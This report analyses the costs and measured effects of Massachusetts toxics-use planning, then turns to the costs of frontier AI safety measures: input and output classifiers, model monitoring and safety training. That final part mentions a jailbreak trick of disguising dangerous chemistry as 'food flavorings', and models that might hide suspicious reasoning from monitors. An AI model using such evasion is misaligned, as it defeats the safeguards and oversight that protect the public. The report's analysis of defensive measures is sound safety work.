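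Individual cases cannot show how a typical factory fared. In the summer of 1995, the agencies that run TURA began evaluating the whole programme, and Becker and Geiser (1997) wrote up the evaluation in *Evaluating Progress*. The evaluation drew on three studies by independent contractors. The cost figures come from *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Currier and Van Atten, 1997), which the consultancy Abt Associates prepared with funding from TURI.

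Abt wrote to all 645 factories that had reported under TURA in 1993 and completed telephone interviews with 434 of them. It then faxed a questionnaire about costs to the 420 that agreed to receive one and got 215 replies, a third of the 645. The factories that replied closely resembled the others in how much of the listed chemicals they used, but factories with savings may still have been keener to answer.

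In the telephone interviews, 70% of respondents said they had found opportunities to reduce their use of toxic chemicals while preparing their 1994 plan. Almost 89% thought that planning had contributed to the reductions they made. These answers suggest that most factories took planning seriously enough to find such opportunities.

Only 40% of the factories that returned the fax reported any change in operating costs as a result of TURA. About 26% of all respondents reported lower costs, 11% reported higher costs and 3% reported a mixture of the two.

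Yet according to Massey, 67% of respondents in the 1997 evaluation named cost savings as a benefit of their projects. The two figures probably differ because a project can save money in one part of a factory and cost money in another. Currier and Van Atten asked about each kind of cost separately. Waste disposal became cheaper at 65 factories and more expensive at 19, and spending on chemicals fell far more often than it rose. But labour costs rose at 79 factories and fell at 22, while compliance costs rose at 83 and fell at 31. Insurance premiums hardly changed anywhere. Full costing involves looking for savings in all these categories, but the factories found them mainly in chemicals, waste and water.

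Planning itself was fairly cheap. A first plan cost an average of $9,782, covering about 124 hours of staff time and $1,865 in consultants' fees. That figure excludes work that the factories said they would have done without the law. An update two years later cost $5,714.

Currier and Van Atten then scaled up the survey answers to all the factories covered by TURA. They estimated total costs of $77 million between 1990 and 1997 and benefits of $91 million:

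| | Millions of 1995 dollars |
|---|---|
| Reporting chemical use | 9.9 |
| Writing and updating plans | 10.1 |
| Annual fees to the state | 29.1 |
| Training and certifying planners | 0.3 |
| New equipment | 27.1 |
| **Total costs** | **76.6** |
| Lower operating costs | 88.2 |
| Federal grants to the programme | 2.3 |
| **Total benefits** | **90.5** |

The estimate understates what the public gained because it leaves out improvements to health and the environment, which were the purpose of the law. Currier and Van Atten could not isolate TURA's effect on them. The estimate is closer to what the factories gained, but it includes federal grants, which did not lower their operating costs. Excluding the grants, the factories gained $11.6 million over eight years, or roughly $2,400 a year each.

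The largest cost was the annual fee, which mostly pays for the agencies' training, research and free advice. If those services helped factories find savings, the fee is part of the cost of finding them. Writing the plans cost only $10.1 million, so comparing the savings with that figure alone makes planning look far more profitable than it was.

Gains also varied widely around the average. For one year of the survey, 87 factories answered the question about operating costs. Their answers ranged from an increase of $60,000 to a saving of $800,000, with an average saving of about $19,000. The factory that saved $800,000 accounts for almost half of that average. This resembles the invented industry in the previous section, in which a few firms make a large discovery and most pay for a search that finds little. One or two unusual replies could therefore have shifted the total of $88.2 million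 by many millions.

### Savings before and after the first plans

The timing of the savings is another reason for caution. Factories credited TURA with savings from 1990 onwards, but they didn't send in their first reports on chemical use until July 1991, and their first plans weren't due until July 1994. The table compares Currier and Van Atten's yearly estimates of those savings with the cost of new equipment, which they spread over 15 years. Respondents had to estimate the figures for 1996 and 1997.

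| Year | Lower operating costs ($ million) | Yearly cost of equipment ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1991 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 11.7 |
| 1992 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 1993 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 1994 | 9.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1995 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 1996 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 1997 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

By 1993, before any plan was due, factories were reporting savings of $9.2 million a year. Some of this may have come from tracking chemicals for the reports, from the state's free advice or from early work on the plans. Some factories may also have credited TURA with improvements they would have made anyway.

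Between 1993 and 1997, yearly savings grew by $2.7 million, but the yearly cost of equipment grew by $5.0 million. The number of factories covered fell, so savings per factory rose faster than the total, from $14,300 to $22,300. The cost of equipment per factory rose even more, from about $3,500 to $13,500.

One plausible explanation is that factories began with cheap changes to how they worked and bought new machines later. The comparison is rough because the factories' answers covered different years, but it gives little support to the idea that the written plans were the main source of the savings.

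In a report on 1996 data, Massachusetts DEP, the state's environmental regulator, called TURA "one of the few environmental laws that saves companies money". That matches the estimated average, but most factories that replied to the survey did not report lower operating costs.

### The 2009 assessment

TURI hired Abt again in 2008, and Massey, who works at the institute, later published the results. Of the 561 factories that had reported under TURA in 2006, 196 (35%) completed an online survey. Of these, 41% said they had saved money through their projects since 2000, compared with 67% in the 1997 evaluation. Respondents were more likely to report increased management attention to environmental practices (55%) and better worker health and safety (51%) than savings.

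The most common change was also the simplest, with 63% of factories improving their operations and maintenance. Another 46% substituted a different input, and the same share recycled or reused the chemical. Only 39% had bought equipment or made another capital investment for a project. About three-quarters of these investments cost less than $100,000, and a third cost less than $10,000.

Factories also explained why they had not done more. Technical problems had stopped projects at 62% of them, high costs at 55%, worries about product quality at 49% and customers' requirements at 45%. For example, one factory that coats metal with zinc tried a purer grade with less lead. The coating was so poor that management went back to the old grade. Another could not stop using cadmium because the Department of Defense specified it for aircraft and parachute parts.

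The same factory can report both savings and obstacles because it shelves projects that would not pay for themselves. The completed projects therefore look more profitable than the full set the factories considered, as in the INFORM study of chemical plants.

Massey writes that it was hard to draw firm conclusions about the size of the savings from the 2009 figures because many respondents could give costs and savings only for the past year. The 41% figure is therefore the share of factories that remembered saving something, whether or not they saved more than they had spent on planning and fees.

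### The 2026 competitiveness report

Hannahan and colleagues make broader claims on behalf of TURI, but they have a stake in the findings because they call for renewed investment in the TURA programme. The programme's fees have not changed since 1989, and its grant funding has fallen by 84% since 2000, adjusted for inflation. Their report set out to describe companies that gained a competitive advantage, so it leaves out firms that tried and failed.

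Even these selected successes are fairly small. The seven companies in their main table save between $8,750 and $57,000 a year, with a median of $31,000. Some of the savings have little to do with the chemical. CD Aero, which makes electronic capacitors, saves about $46,000 a year after replacing an outdated solvent-based cleaning machine with a water-based one, but more than $35,000 of that comes from lower steam and electricity costs. CD Aero would probably have replaced the old machine eventually, so the programme may have brought this saving forward rather than created it.

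Several of the report's larger figures need qualification:

- **A 50% drop in operating costs within seven years of TURA's adoption.** Hannahan and colleagues cite the 1997 evaluation for this, but the benefit-cost study prepared for that evaluation found nothing similar. It put the average saving at about $22,000 per factory in 1997. That would be half the operating costs only of a factory that cost $44,000 a year to run, and TURA covers factories with at least ten full-time employees.
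- **Savings of $4.5 million a year between 2000 and 2006.** This comes from the 2009 survey, in which many respondents could not recall costs and savings beyond the past year.
- **Yearly savings of $1,150 for every $1,000 of TURI business grants.** This leaves out what the companies invested themselves. TURI's work on replacing one group of hazardous solvents gives a fuller picture. It involved $1.4 million of investment and produced savings of $270,000 a year, so the payback time was just over five years.
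- **A 51% rise in production at TURA factories between 2000 and 2023.** Hannahan and colleagues do not compare this with similar factories elsewhere, so it cannot show that TURA made these factories more competitive.

Some savings exist only because of regulation. Steel Art, a sign maker, saves $52,275 a year, including $7,150 from no longer having to comply with TURA and federal hazardous waste rules. Another company saves $6,825 a year in TURA fees alone by giving up a listed chemical. These fees work like a tax on the chemical, so a company that avoids them has not discovered waste in its production.

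The report is more useful on the cost of searching. Experienced planners told TURI that a plan now costs between $1,500, for a simple renewal covering one chemical, and $10,000, for a large company's new plan covering several. Finding a workable substitute costs extra. Hannahan and colleagues cite an industry estimate of $20,500 for replacing trichloroethylene, a carcinogenic solvent used to clean metal parts. The total includes $7,500 for researching the options, $4,000 for laboratory tests, $8,000 for adjusting the equipment and process, and $1,000 for evaluating the results. A company that paid that amount and then saved $8,750 a year, like the smallest saver in the main table, would need more than two years to recover the cost of the search.

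Massachusetts companies can get free help with much of this work from TURI, which is supported by fees from all TURA factories. This makes many more projects worthwhile for an individual company. The Massachusetts savings therefore came from a planning mandate combined with subsidised research, and a state that copied only the mandate should expect fewer savings.

### The planners' part

The results also depended on who wrote the plan. Campbell and Levenstein interviewed toxics use reduction planners for a 2001 study, which Massey summarises. The planners ranged from "active planners", who took the lead in their factories and brought about significant change, to "resistant planners", who did not promote real reductions. Campbell and Levenstein argued that TURA's success was limited because companies put very different amounts of effort into planning and the state set no clear quality standards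 for the plans.

This helps explain why the same legal duty produced large savings at some factories and none at others. The costing rule specifies what a plan must contain, but it cannot make a planner search hard for alternatives. If a planner concludes that nothing is worth doing, the factory may have no cheap options left, or the planner may not have looked for them.

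## How much of the reduction planning caused, and whether it lasted

Toxic releases fell more at plants in states with planning laws than at plants elsewhere. This is the best evidence that planning mandates reduce pollution, but it does not show that they do so by uncovering savings. Other policies could also explain part of the fall. Massachusetts, for example, also gave factories free advice, charged them fees and made them report their chemical use.

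### What the official figures measure

TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act Overview* reports that companies under TURA cut their use of toxic chemicals by 66% between 1990 and 2016, their byproduct by 72% and their on-site releases by 92%. The raw total for use barely fell in the first 13 years. Covered factories used 1.22 billion pounds of listed chemicals in 1990 and 1.2 billion pounds in 2003, according to *The Effect of Providing On-site Technical Assistance for Toxics Use Reduction* (Reibstein, 2006). But over that period the state added chemicals to the list, the group of covered factories changed, and most companies increased production.

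Reibstein therefore compares each factory's actual chemical use with the amount expected if use had grown in proportion to production. If a factory uses 20,000 pounds of solvent in its first year and then increases production by half, its expected use is 30,000 pounds. If its actual use stays at 20,000 pounds, the calculation shows a reduction of 10,000 pounds. By this measure, Massachusetts factories used about 500 million pounds less than expected between 1993 and 2002. This is a fair way to judge efficiency, but it assumes that chemical use normally rises in proportion to production, and Reibstein calls the results best estimates.

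Chemicals that disappear from the reports cause a bigger problem. A factory that cleans parts with a listed solvent usually has to report it only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. If the factory goes from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, the solvent drops out of the data, and Reibstein's method treats a cut of about 10% as complete elimination. About a third of the chemicals in his data dropped out. Many factories may have stopped using them, but some companies failed to report. When the state offered an amnesty in 2015 and 2016, more than 130 facilities sent in missing reports on over 220 chemicals, according to the Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance's *Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2016* (2017). This was a substantial gap, since only 463 companies filed reports in the 2016 fiscal year.

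The measured reduction also depends on the starting year. Reibstein ignored all data from before 1993 because many companies had not yet learned to report accurately, whereas TURI's percentages start in 1990.

Even perfect figures for Massachusetts could not show what its factories would have done without TURA, and releases were falling across the country. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011) followed thousands of American factories and found that their average releases fell by about two-thirds between 1988 and 2003. Over that period the federal government tightened air pollution rules, an international treaty phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and factories had to publish their releases. Massachusetts factories would have faced all of these pressures even without a planning mandate.

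### Plants with and without a planning law

Measuring the effect of planning therefore requires a comparison with plants that did not have to plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared plants in the 14 states that adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with plants in states that did not. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants through the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database to which factories report their releases every year. For each plant she recorded the pounds of toxic chemicals released, the pollution prevention activities and the number of chemicals reported. Counting the chemicals helps to detect plants that have merely slipped below a reporting threshold.

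Plants under the planning laws had larger decreases in total pounds released. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means preventing waste instead of treating it.

As an invented example, suppose average releases fall from 100,000 to 60,000 pounds at plants with a planning law, and from 130,000 to 110,000 at plants without one. If the first group would also have fallen by 20,000 pounds without the law, then the law caused only half of its 40,000-pound fall. National influences such as federal air rules cancel out if they affect both groups equally. Permanent differences between the groups also cancel out, because the calculation uses only the change at each plant.

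The calculation does not cancel out differences that grow over time. If plants in the planning states were already improving faster, the estimated effect of the law includes progress that was under way before it passed. In a chapter of the book *Leveraging the Private Sector*, Bennear reported that states with planning laws had lower releases even before the laws took effect. Speir, in a 2007 review with the same title as the book, concludes that this undermines any suggestion that the laws caused the decreases.

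His objection is too strong if applied to the 2007 study, because a lower starting level does not by itself distort a comparison of changes. But it is still a warning sign, because states that started out cleaner may have had stricter regulators, or industries already moving away from toxic chemicals, and their plants might have improved faster under any law. Bui also found that, on nearly every measure, factories in the states with the most demanding pollution prevention programmes released less than other factories before those programmes began.

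The comparison also measures releases, whereas a law like TURA aims to reduce chemical use. Reibstein notes that only Massachusetts and New Jersey required factories to report how much of each chemical they used, so a study of many states has to rely on releases. A factory can lower its releases with a filter at the end of the pipe. Bennear's finding on source reduction suggests that at least some of the improvement came from prevention. But factories report their own source reduction, and one that has just written a plan may be better at listing what it does.

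Judging by Bennear's study, the planning laws probably lowered releases. The study compared far more plants than any survey of TURA factories did, and it did not depend on managers' opinions of the law.

### What came with the plans

Bennear's comparison measures the combined effect of a state's planning mandate and everything the state introduced with it. In Massachusetts, that included advice for companies, training for planners and funding for research. The state's three TURA agencies spent about $2.7 million in the 2016 fiscal year, and roughly four-fifths of it went to the two agencies that provide these services. The third, which enforces the reporting and planning duties, spent the rest.

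Bui tried to measure such components separately, using data on 7,157 factories between 1988 and 2003 and on 38 state pollution prevention programmes. When a state adopted a programme, average releases were about 12% lower than she would otherwise have expected. The reduction was about 24% in states that acted before 1990. In states that acted later, it was about 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

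She attributes the gap to factories in the later states having already learned from the earlier states by the time their own programmes began. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, tested this and found that knowledge spread mainly within industries and not between neighbouring states. A metal finisher in a state without a programme, for example, could have learned from metal finishers in a distant state that had one. If so, comparisons between states understate what the programmes achieved, because plants in states without a programme benefited too. The same would apply to Bennear's study.

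Bui divides the programmes into two groups. Technical assistance, educational outreach and grants make prevention cheaper for the factory. Filing fees and penalties for not reporting help regulators to monitor it. The two groups had different effects:

- **Cheaper prevention.** Bui concludes that technical assistance and education were the most successful programmes, although the results varied with the chemicals and states she included. Bui and Kapon found that technical assistance reduced releases only of chemicals that no other rule controlled. For every $100,000 of federal grants for such work, average releases in the state fell by 1% to 1.5%.
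- **Closer monitoring.** Filing fees went together with higher reported releases, possibly because factories began to report more carefully. Penalties for not reporting reduced releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily check.

These results fit the idea that factories lacked information and acted once somebody supplied it cheaply. But none of Bui's categories is a requirement to write a plan, so her study cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the other programmes. She also left states with numerical reduction goals out of her main results, probably including Massachusetts, which had such a goal.

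Bui's data also include few observations from before the state programmes to compare the later figures with. The data begin in 1988, and 61% of the factories were in states that had adopted a programme by 1989. Only 8% of the observations come from before a programme existed. Bui also credits the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 with reductions of 65% to 76%. That estimate is hard to accept, because the act applied to every factory at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. It probably includes the effects of other national changes around the same time.

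### The effect of on-site advice

Reibstein's study of Massachusetts comes closer to separating the effect of advice from the effect of planning. He worked for the Office of Technical Assistance (OTA), whose engineers make free, confidential visits to factories and suggest ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. Companies do not have to accept a visit or follow the suggestions. OTA visited 443 of the TURA facilities in his data between 1993 and 2002 and did not visit the other 612.

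Companies' reductions in toxics use were on average 9.4% larger after an OTA visit than before it, a statistically significant difference. Reibstein also compared the visited companies with those that OTA never visited and those it visited only later. The visited companies did far better than both groups in the year of the visit and the year after. He associates the visits with a total reduction of 63 million pounds over six years. An independent statistical analysis at Boston University also found that OTA's help explained significant reductions.

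All these companies had the same duty to plan, whether or not OTA visited them, so the duty cannot explain the difference between them. Advice seems to have added something that planning alone did not, presumably because an outside engineer could see options that some of the visited companies had missed in their own plans.

The main reason for doubt is that companies chose when to invite OTA. A manager who has already decided to replace a solvent has a good reason to ask for help, and the company's use would then have fallen even without a visit. Comparing visited companies with those that OTA visited later partly addresses this problem, since both groups were willing to ask for advice, but it doesn't account for when they asked. Another reason for doubt is that OTA was evaluating its own service.

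Enforcement also led to some of the visits. Reibstein writes that many companies sought help after the state or another authority found them violating a rule. Of OTA's 70 visits in the 2016 fiscal year, 32 followed a referral from another public agency, and 106 of its 164 recommendations concerned compliance with regulations. Companies had carried out or planned to carry out more than two-thirds of the recommendations. They would have needed to do some of that work to avoid penalties, whether or not it saved money.

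### Why a factory might act without finding a saving

Fear of stricter regulation, like the prospect of savings, could have led factories to reduce their releases. Bui suggests that some did so to make new rules less likely. Two studies that Speir reviews also suggest that government pressure mattered. Robert Kagan examined 14 pulp mills around the world and found that the largest improvements came when governments tightened their standards. Managers' attitudes mattered as well, but cost deterred even the most committed from reducing pollution far more than their competitors did. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied an initiative to clean up the Charles River in Boston, whose success earlier researchers had credited to its public performance goal. They found that enforcement of existing rules, and the threat of it, played a significant part.

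Public disclosure may also have reduced releases, because factories may not want to appear near the top of a published list. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong evidence that the Toxics Release Inventory changed companies' behaviour, and two that found little or none. The inventory covered plants in every state, so it cannot easily explain why releases fell more in the states with planning laws. But those states also made plants track their use of toxic chemicals, and Massachusetts required companies to report it. This extra scrutiny might have led companies to cut releases even if their plans had contained nothing useful.

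The studies of releases do not measure what the changes cost or saved the factories, so they cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. A plant that installs a water-based washing line for fear of a ban on its solvent looks the same in Bennear's data as one that installs the line to save money. Her results support the claim that planning laws lower releases, but they do not establish that the laws do so through win-win discoveries. The main evidence for that is still the firms' own reports of savings and the planners' accounts.

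Even when a company clearly saved money, it can be hard to tell whether planning under TURA was the cause. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* describes Acushnet, which used to spend $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene to clean metal rings for car bearings. It switched to a cheaper water-based cleaner that worked just as well. Its director of environmental affairs said that TURA "took us to the next level", but Acushnet had committed to environmental planning before the law passed. TURA may have brought the switch forward by several years, or the company may have been about to make it anyway.

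### Whether the gains lasted

If planning works by helping factories find cheap improvements, it should achieve less each time a factory repeats it. A factory can fix a leaking valve or put a lid on a tank only once. New substitutes and machines come onto the market, but perhaps not every two years.

There is little direct evidence on later rounds of planning. A smaller share of TURA factories reported savings in the 2009 assessment than in the 1997 evaluation, which would be consistent with fewer cheap options remaining. Official figures show reductions continuing until 2016, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much the later plans contributed.

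Bui found that the effects of some programmes faded. In the states that adopted programmes early, educational outreach brought a large reduction that later shrank. For chemicals outside the federal air rules, the effect of technical assistance grew slowly in early-adopting states but declined in states that adopted programmes later. Bui suggests that factories may have become less worried about regulation as the years passed without strict new rules on toxic releases. If so, a programme's effect could fade even at factories that still had cheap improvements to make.

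Another study in Speir's review suggests that planning mostly leads to changes a facility can make without its parent company. Richard Andrews and two colleagues surveyed managers about the environmental performance of their facilities. The managers reported improvements mainly in energy use, recycling, hazardous waste, and leaks and spills, which a facility's staff can control. Larger cuts in air and water pollution usually require new equipment or a different product, so the parent company has to decide on them. The survey recorded only managers' impressions, but they are consistent with reports from TURA factories, where the most common change was improved operations and maintenance.

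In 2006 the state legislature stopped requiring experienced factories to repeat the same exercise indefinitely. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Amending the Toxics Use Reduction Act*, a factory that has completed one toxics use reduction plan and two updates may choose one of three options in later years:

- another update of its toxics plan
- a resource conservation plan, which looks for ways to use less energy, water or materials
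- an environmental management system, a permanent set of procedures for setting environmental targets and measuring progress towards them

The act does not explain the change, but the rule that a factory must first complete three rounds suggests that legislators expected later rounds to yield less. They evidently thought some options still remained, because a factory that chooses a resource conservation plan must return to toxic chemicals in the next planning year. The act also lowered the reporting threshold for the most hazardous substances to 1,000 pounds a year, which brought more uses of them into the programme, and ordered OTA to report every year on what was stopping businesses from reducing toxics.

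The first resource conservation plans found plenty to improve. Fischer (2009), in *Alternative Planning*, a presentation for the state's environmental regulator, adds up what they identified:

| Subject | Plans | Use per year | Potential reduction per year | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 14 | 260 million kWh | 42 million kWh | 16% |
| Water | 8 | 370 million gallons | 38 million gallons | 10% |
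| Materials in solid waste | 3 | 2.3 million pounds | 300,000 pounds | 13% |

Many of the measures that factories carried out were simple, such as repairing leaks in compressed air and steam systems, fitting motion sensors to lights and insulating boiler pipes. These factories had already been through at least three rounds of toxics planning, yet they still found ordinary waste when they examined a subject other than toxics. This supports the view that planning helps mainly by directing managers' attention to something they have neglected. It also suggests that the benefit is greatest the first time they look.

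The evidence is limited because only a few factories had written such plans, and the table shows potential reductions, not completed ones. The factories that expected to find the most may also have been the first to choose the new option. Still, the concern about repeated planning persisted. The Massachusetts TURA Program's *TURA Program Strengthening Ad Hoc Committee* records that the state later convened a committee to make planning more effective and more valuable to businesses.

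## What frontier AI safety measures cost the developer

A factory that replaces a solvent with water no longer has to buy the solvent. Most frontier AI safety measures don't eliminate an existing expense in this way. They add computing, staff time or delay, or remove some of the model's capabilities. AI researchers often call this safety cost the alignment tax. Published examples range from about 1% of the compute needed to run a model to the loss of a planned release.

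In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the cost of a safety measure reduces M, the implementation payoff. A modest business benefit might persuade a developer to adopt a measure that costs 1%, but the developer would need a much larger benefit, or a legal requirement, to adopt one that delays a product by months.

### Three kinds of safety cost

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, divides the cost into three kinds:

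- **Performance cost.** The safer model does worse at some task than it would have done without the safety measure.
- **Development cost.** The developer spends researchers' time, compute and money on the measure, including payments to people who rate the model's answers.
- **Time-to-deployment cost.** The developer needs longer to turn a newly trained model into one that is safe enough to release.

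Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. He did not expect this trend to resolve the question of cost, since sufficiently capable models would need new methods.

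A lower test score is hard to compare with a wage bill, so Leike expresses lost performance as extra compute. When a safety measure lowers a model's score on a task, the developer can often recover the score by having the model do more work on each question, for example by generating several answers and keeping the best. If the safer model needs T% more compute than the original to reach the same score, the safety cost is T%.

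Generating two answers instead of one for every task increases compute by 100%. Generating four answers for a tenth of tasks and one for the rest increases it by 30%, because 100 tasks then need 130 answers (90 for the single-answer tasks and 40 for the others). Leike gives 40% for this example, but that includes all four answers as extra, even though the original model would have produced one of them anyway.

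The conversion works only where extra compute can make up the loss. If a developer stops a model from answering questions about viruses, a virologist cannot get the answers back by paying for more compute.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance penalty might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because business customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and attracted fewer users. He admitted that the products differed in other ways, so the example is only suggestive.

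### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

The best-documented costs are those of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These are smaller AI models that check a user's prompts and the main model's answers, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what to allow. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and they focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

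Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) also reports a test on 5,000 real conversations, in which the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes this increase as not statistically significant. The extra compute was therefore the more serious drawback, and 23.7% is well above the level that worried Leike.

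In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system to make it stronger and cheaper to run. Attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers so that they looked harmless on their own, for instance by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". The researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, which made the system harder to break but 50% more expensive. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passed only about a tenth of exchanges on to the more expensive one.

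In the final version, a linear probe replaces the low-compute classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to internal calculations the main model already performs. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a fragment of text), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

| System | Compute, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
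|---|---|---|---|
| **Older classifiers** | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| **Question and answer read together** | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| **Cheap classifier in front** | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| **Probe in front** | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost, which was itself 23.7% of the main model's cost, so the new overhead is about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The percentage would probably be higher for a cheaper model, because the second classifier costs much the same whichever model it checks.

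Refusals of harmless queries also fell, though by less than the 87% (from 0.38% to 0.05%) that Anthropic reports. When Cunningham and colleagues included their version of the older classifiers in the same comparison, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the fall about a third. The reduction in compute is much better established.

### Monitoring models and keeping their reasoning readable

OpenAI's figure for monitoring its own models is about twenty times as high. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute models use to produce their output) being monitored. The exact percentage varies widely between training and evaluation runs.

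This monitoring covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and evaluations in which a model can use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, it also covers all other work with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work, so false alarms take up time as well as compute.

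The two companies' figures measure different things. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous information in a conversation, while OpenAI's investigators may have to reconstruct what an agent did over hours of work on a computer. The 20% figure is also a share of the monitored compute only, so it is a smaller share of the company's total. If a developer monitored a quarter of its compute, the overhead would be 5% of the total.

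Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning stays readable and honest. To keep it that way, the developer may also have to give up training methods that produce better results but less readable reasoning. It may have to avoid penalising the model for suspicious thoughts too, since the model might learn to hide them instead of changing its behaviour.

Leike's conversion can be used to measure the cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model reasoning in plain English needs 1,200 tokens to solve a problem, while a rival model of the same size needs 1,000 tokens of a shorthand that people can't read. The readable model then has a safety cost of 20%, not counting the cost of a monitor. This cost could grow. If someone finds a way for models to reason without words using a tenth of the compute, a developer that insists on readable reasoning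 will pay ten times as much as its competitors to solve the same problem.

### Safety training and reasoning scores

Safety training changes the model, so it can damage abilities unrelated to safety. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) reviews earlier findings and describes mostly small losses. Niu and colleagues designed a training method to protect capabilities and found that most test scores fell by less than 1%, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Mou and colleagues confined safety training to a small part of the model's internal space and also kept losses within 1%. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning declined more than other abilities.

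An average loss of 1% can therefore hide a larger loss in the skills developers compete on hardest. But developers can avoid some of this loss. When training the first InstructGPT, OpenAI noticed lower scores in question answering and translation, and recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Safety training can also improve a model in ways customers value, and those improvements count as benefits.

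### Young's account of when safety and capability conflict

Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tries to explain why safety training damages some abilities but not others. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and that each capability has its own direction. Moving the points in the safety direction makes the model safer, and moving them in the mathematics direction makes it better at mathematics.

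Training shifts the points, but developers limit the size of the shift, B, so that the model does not change too much. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, the greatest possible safety gain, ΔS, for a given change in capability, ΔC, is:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos² α. The table sets B to 1 and compares training for safety alone, regardless of the effect on the capability, with training for as much safety as possible while leaving the capability unchanged.

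| Angle | Tax rate | Change in capability when training pursues safety alone | Safety gain when capability stays unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| **60°** | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| **90°** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **120°** | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| **180°** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The tradeoff depends on the angle between the direction of change that improves a model's safety and the direction that improves its mathematics. At 90°, the developer gets the full safety gain without losing any mathematical ability. At 120°, it can keep the model's mathematics scores by giving up 13% of the safety gain, or take the whole gain and accept lower scores. At 180°, every gain in safety reduces mathematical ability by the same amount.

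The paper describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which safety gains reduce capability almost one for one. Its equation gives the opposite result, because at 0° the change in safety (ΔS) equals the change in capability (ΔC), so the two rise together. The tax rate doesn't show this because it squares the cosine, which gives the same value at 60° as at 120°. Young allows for a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, but a developer that measured only the tax rate could not tell whether safety training would help or harm its model. The rate is better read as a measure of how closely safety and a capability are connected.

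Young's other main result is that part of the tax rate shrinks as models grow, provided that the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. This part arises because a model has to pack many features into a limited number of dimensions, which makes unrelated features overlap slightly by accident. If the features' directions are random, it is on average the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, it would be 2.5% in a model with 4,000 dimensions and about 0.6% in one with 16,000.

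The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves. A model needs similar skills to persuade and to manipulate, and similar knowledge to teach advanced chemistry and to help make a chemical weapon. Young argues that no increase in model size will separate the tasks in each pair. Researchers could test this by measuring the loss on each task across a family of models and seeing whether it shrinks or levels off as the models get larger.

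The theory rests on several assumptions that may fail. Safety might not correspond to a straight direction, and the results hold only for small changes to the model. The results also describe average behaviour, while a safety measure against weapons has to withstand the most skilled attackers, which Young expects to cost more. The packing result assumes random directions, which real models do not learn. The theory also assumes that the developer has found the right safety direction. Young notes that the theory fits the earlier findings but does not count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit them equally well.

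### Evaluation before release and security

Evaluations before release cost little compared with a frontier model's revenue. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours, less than one person's working year, trying to break Anthropic's newest classifiers. Even at an assumed $200 an hour, that work would cost about $350,000, or 0.07% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. A full evaluation covers many more risks and so costs more, but the cost would have to be many times higher to matter much to a large developer.

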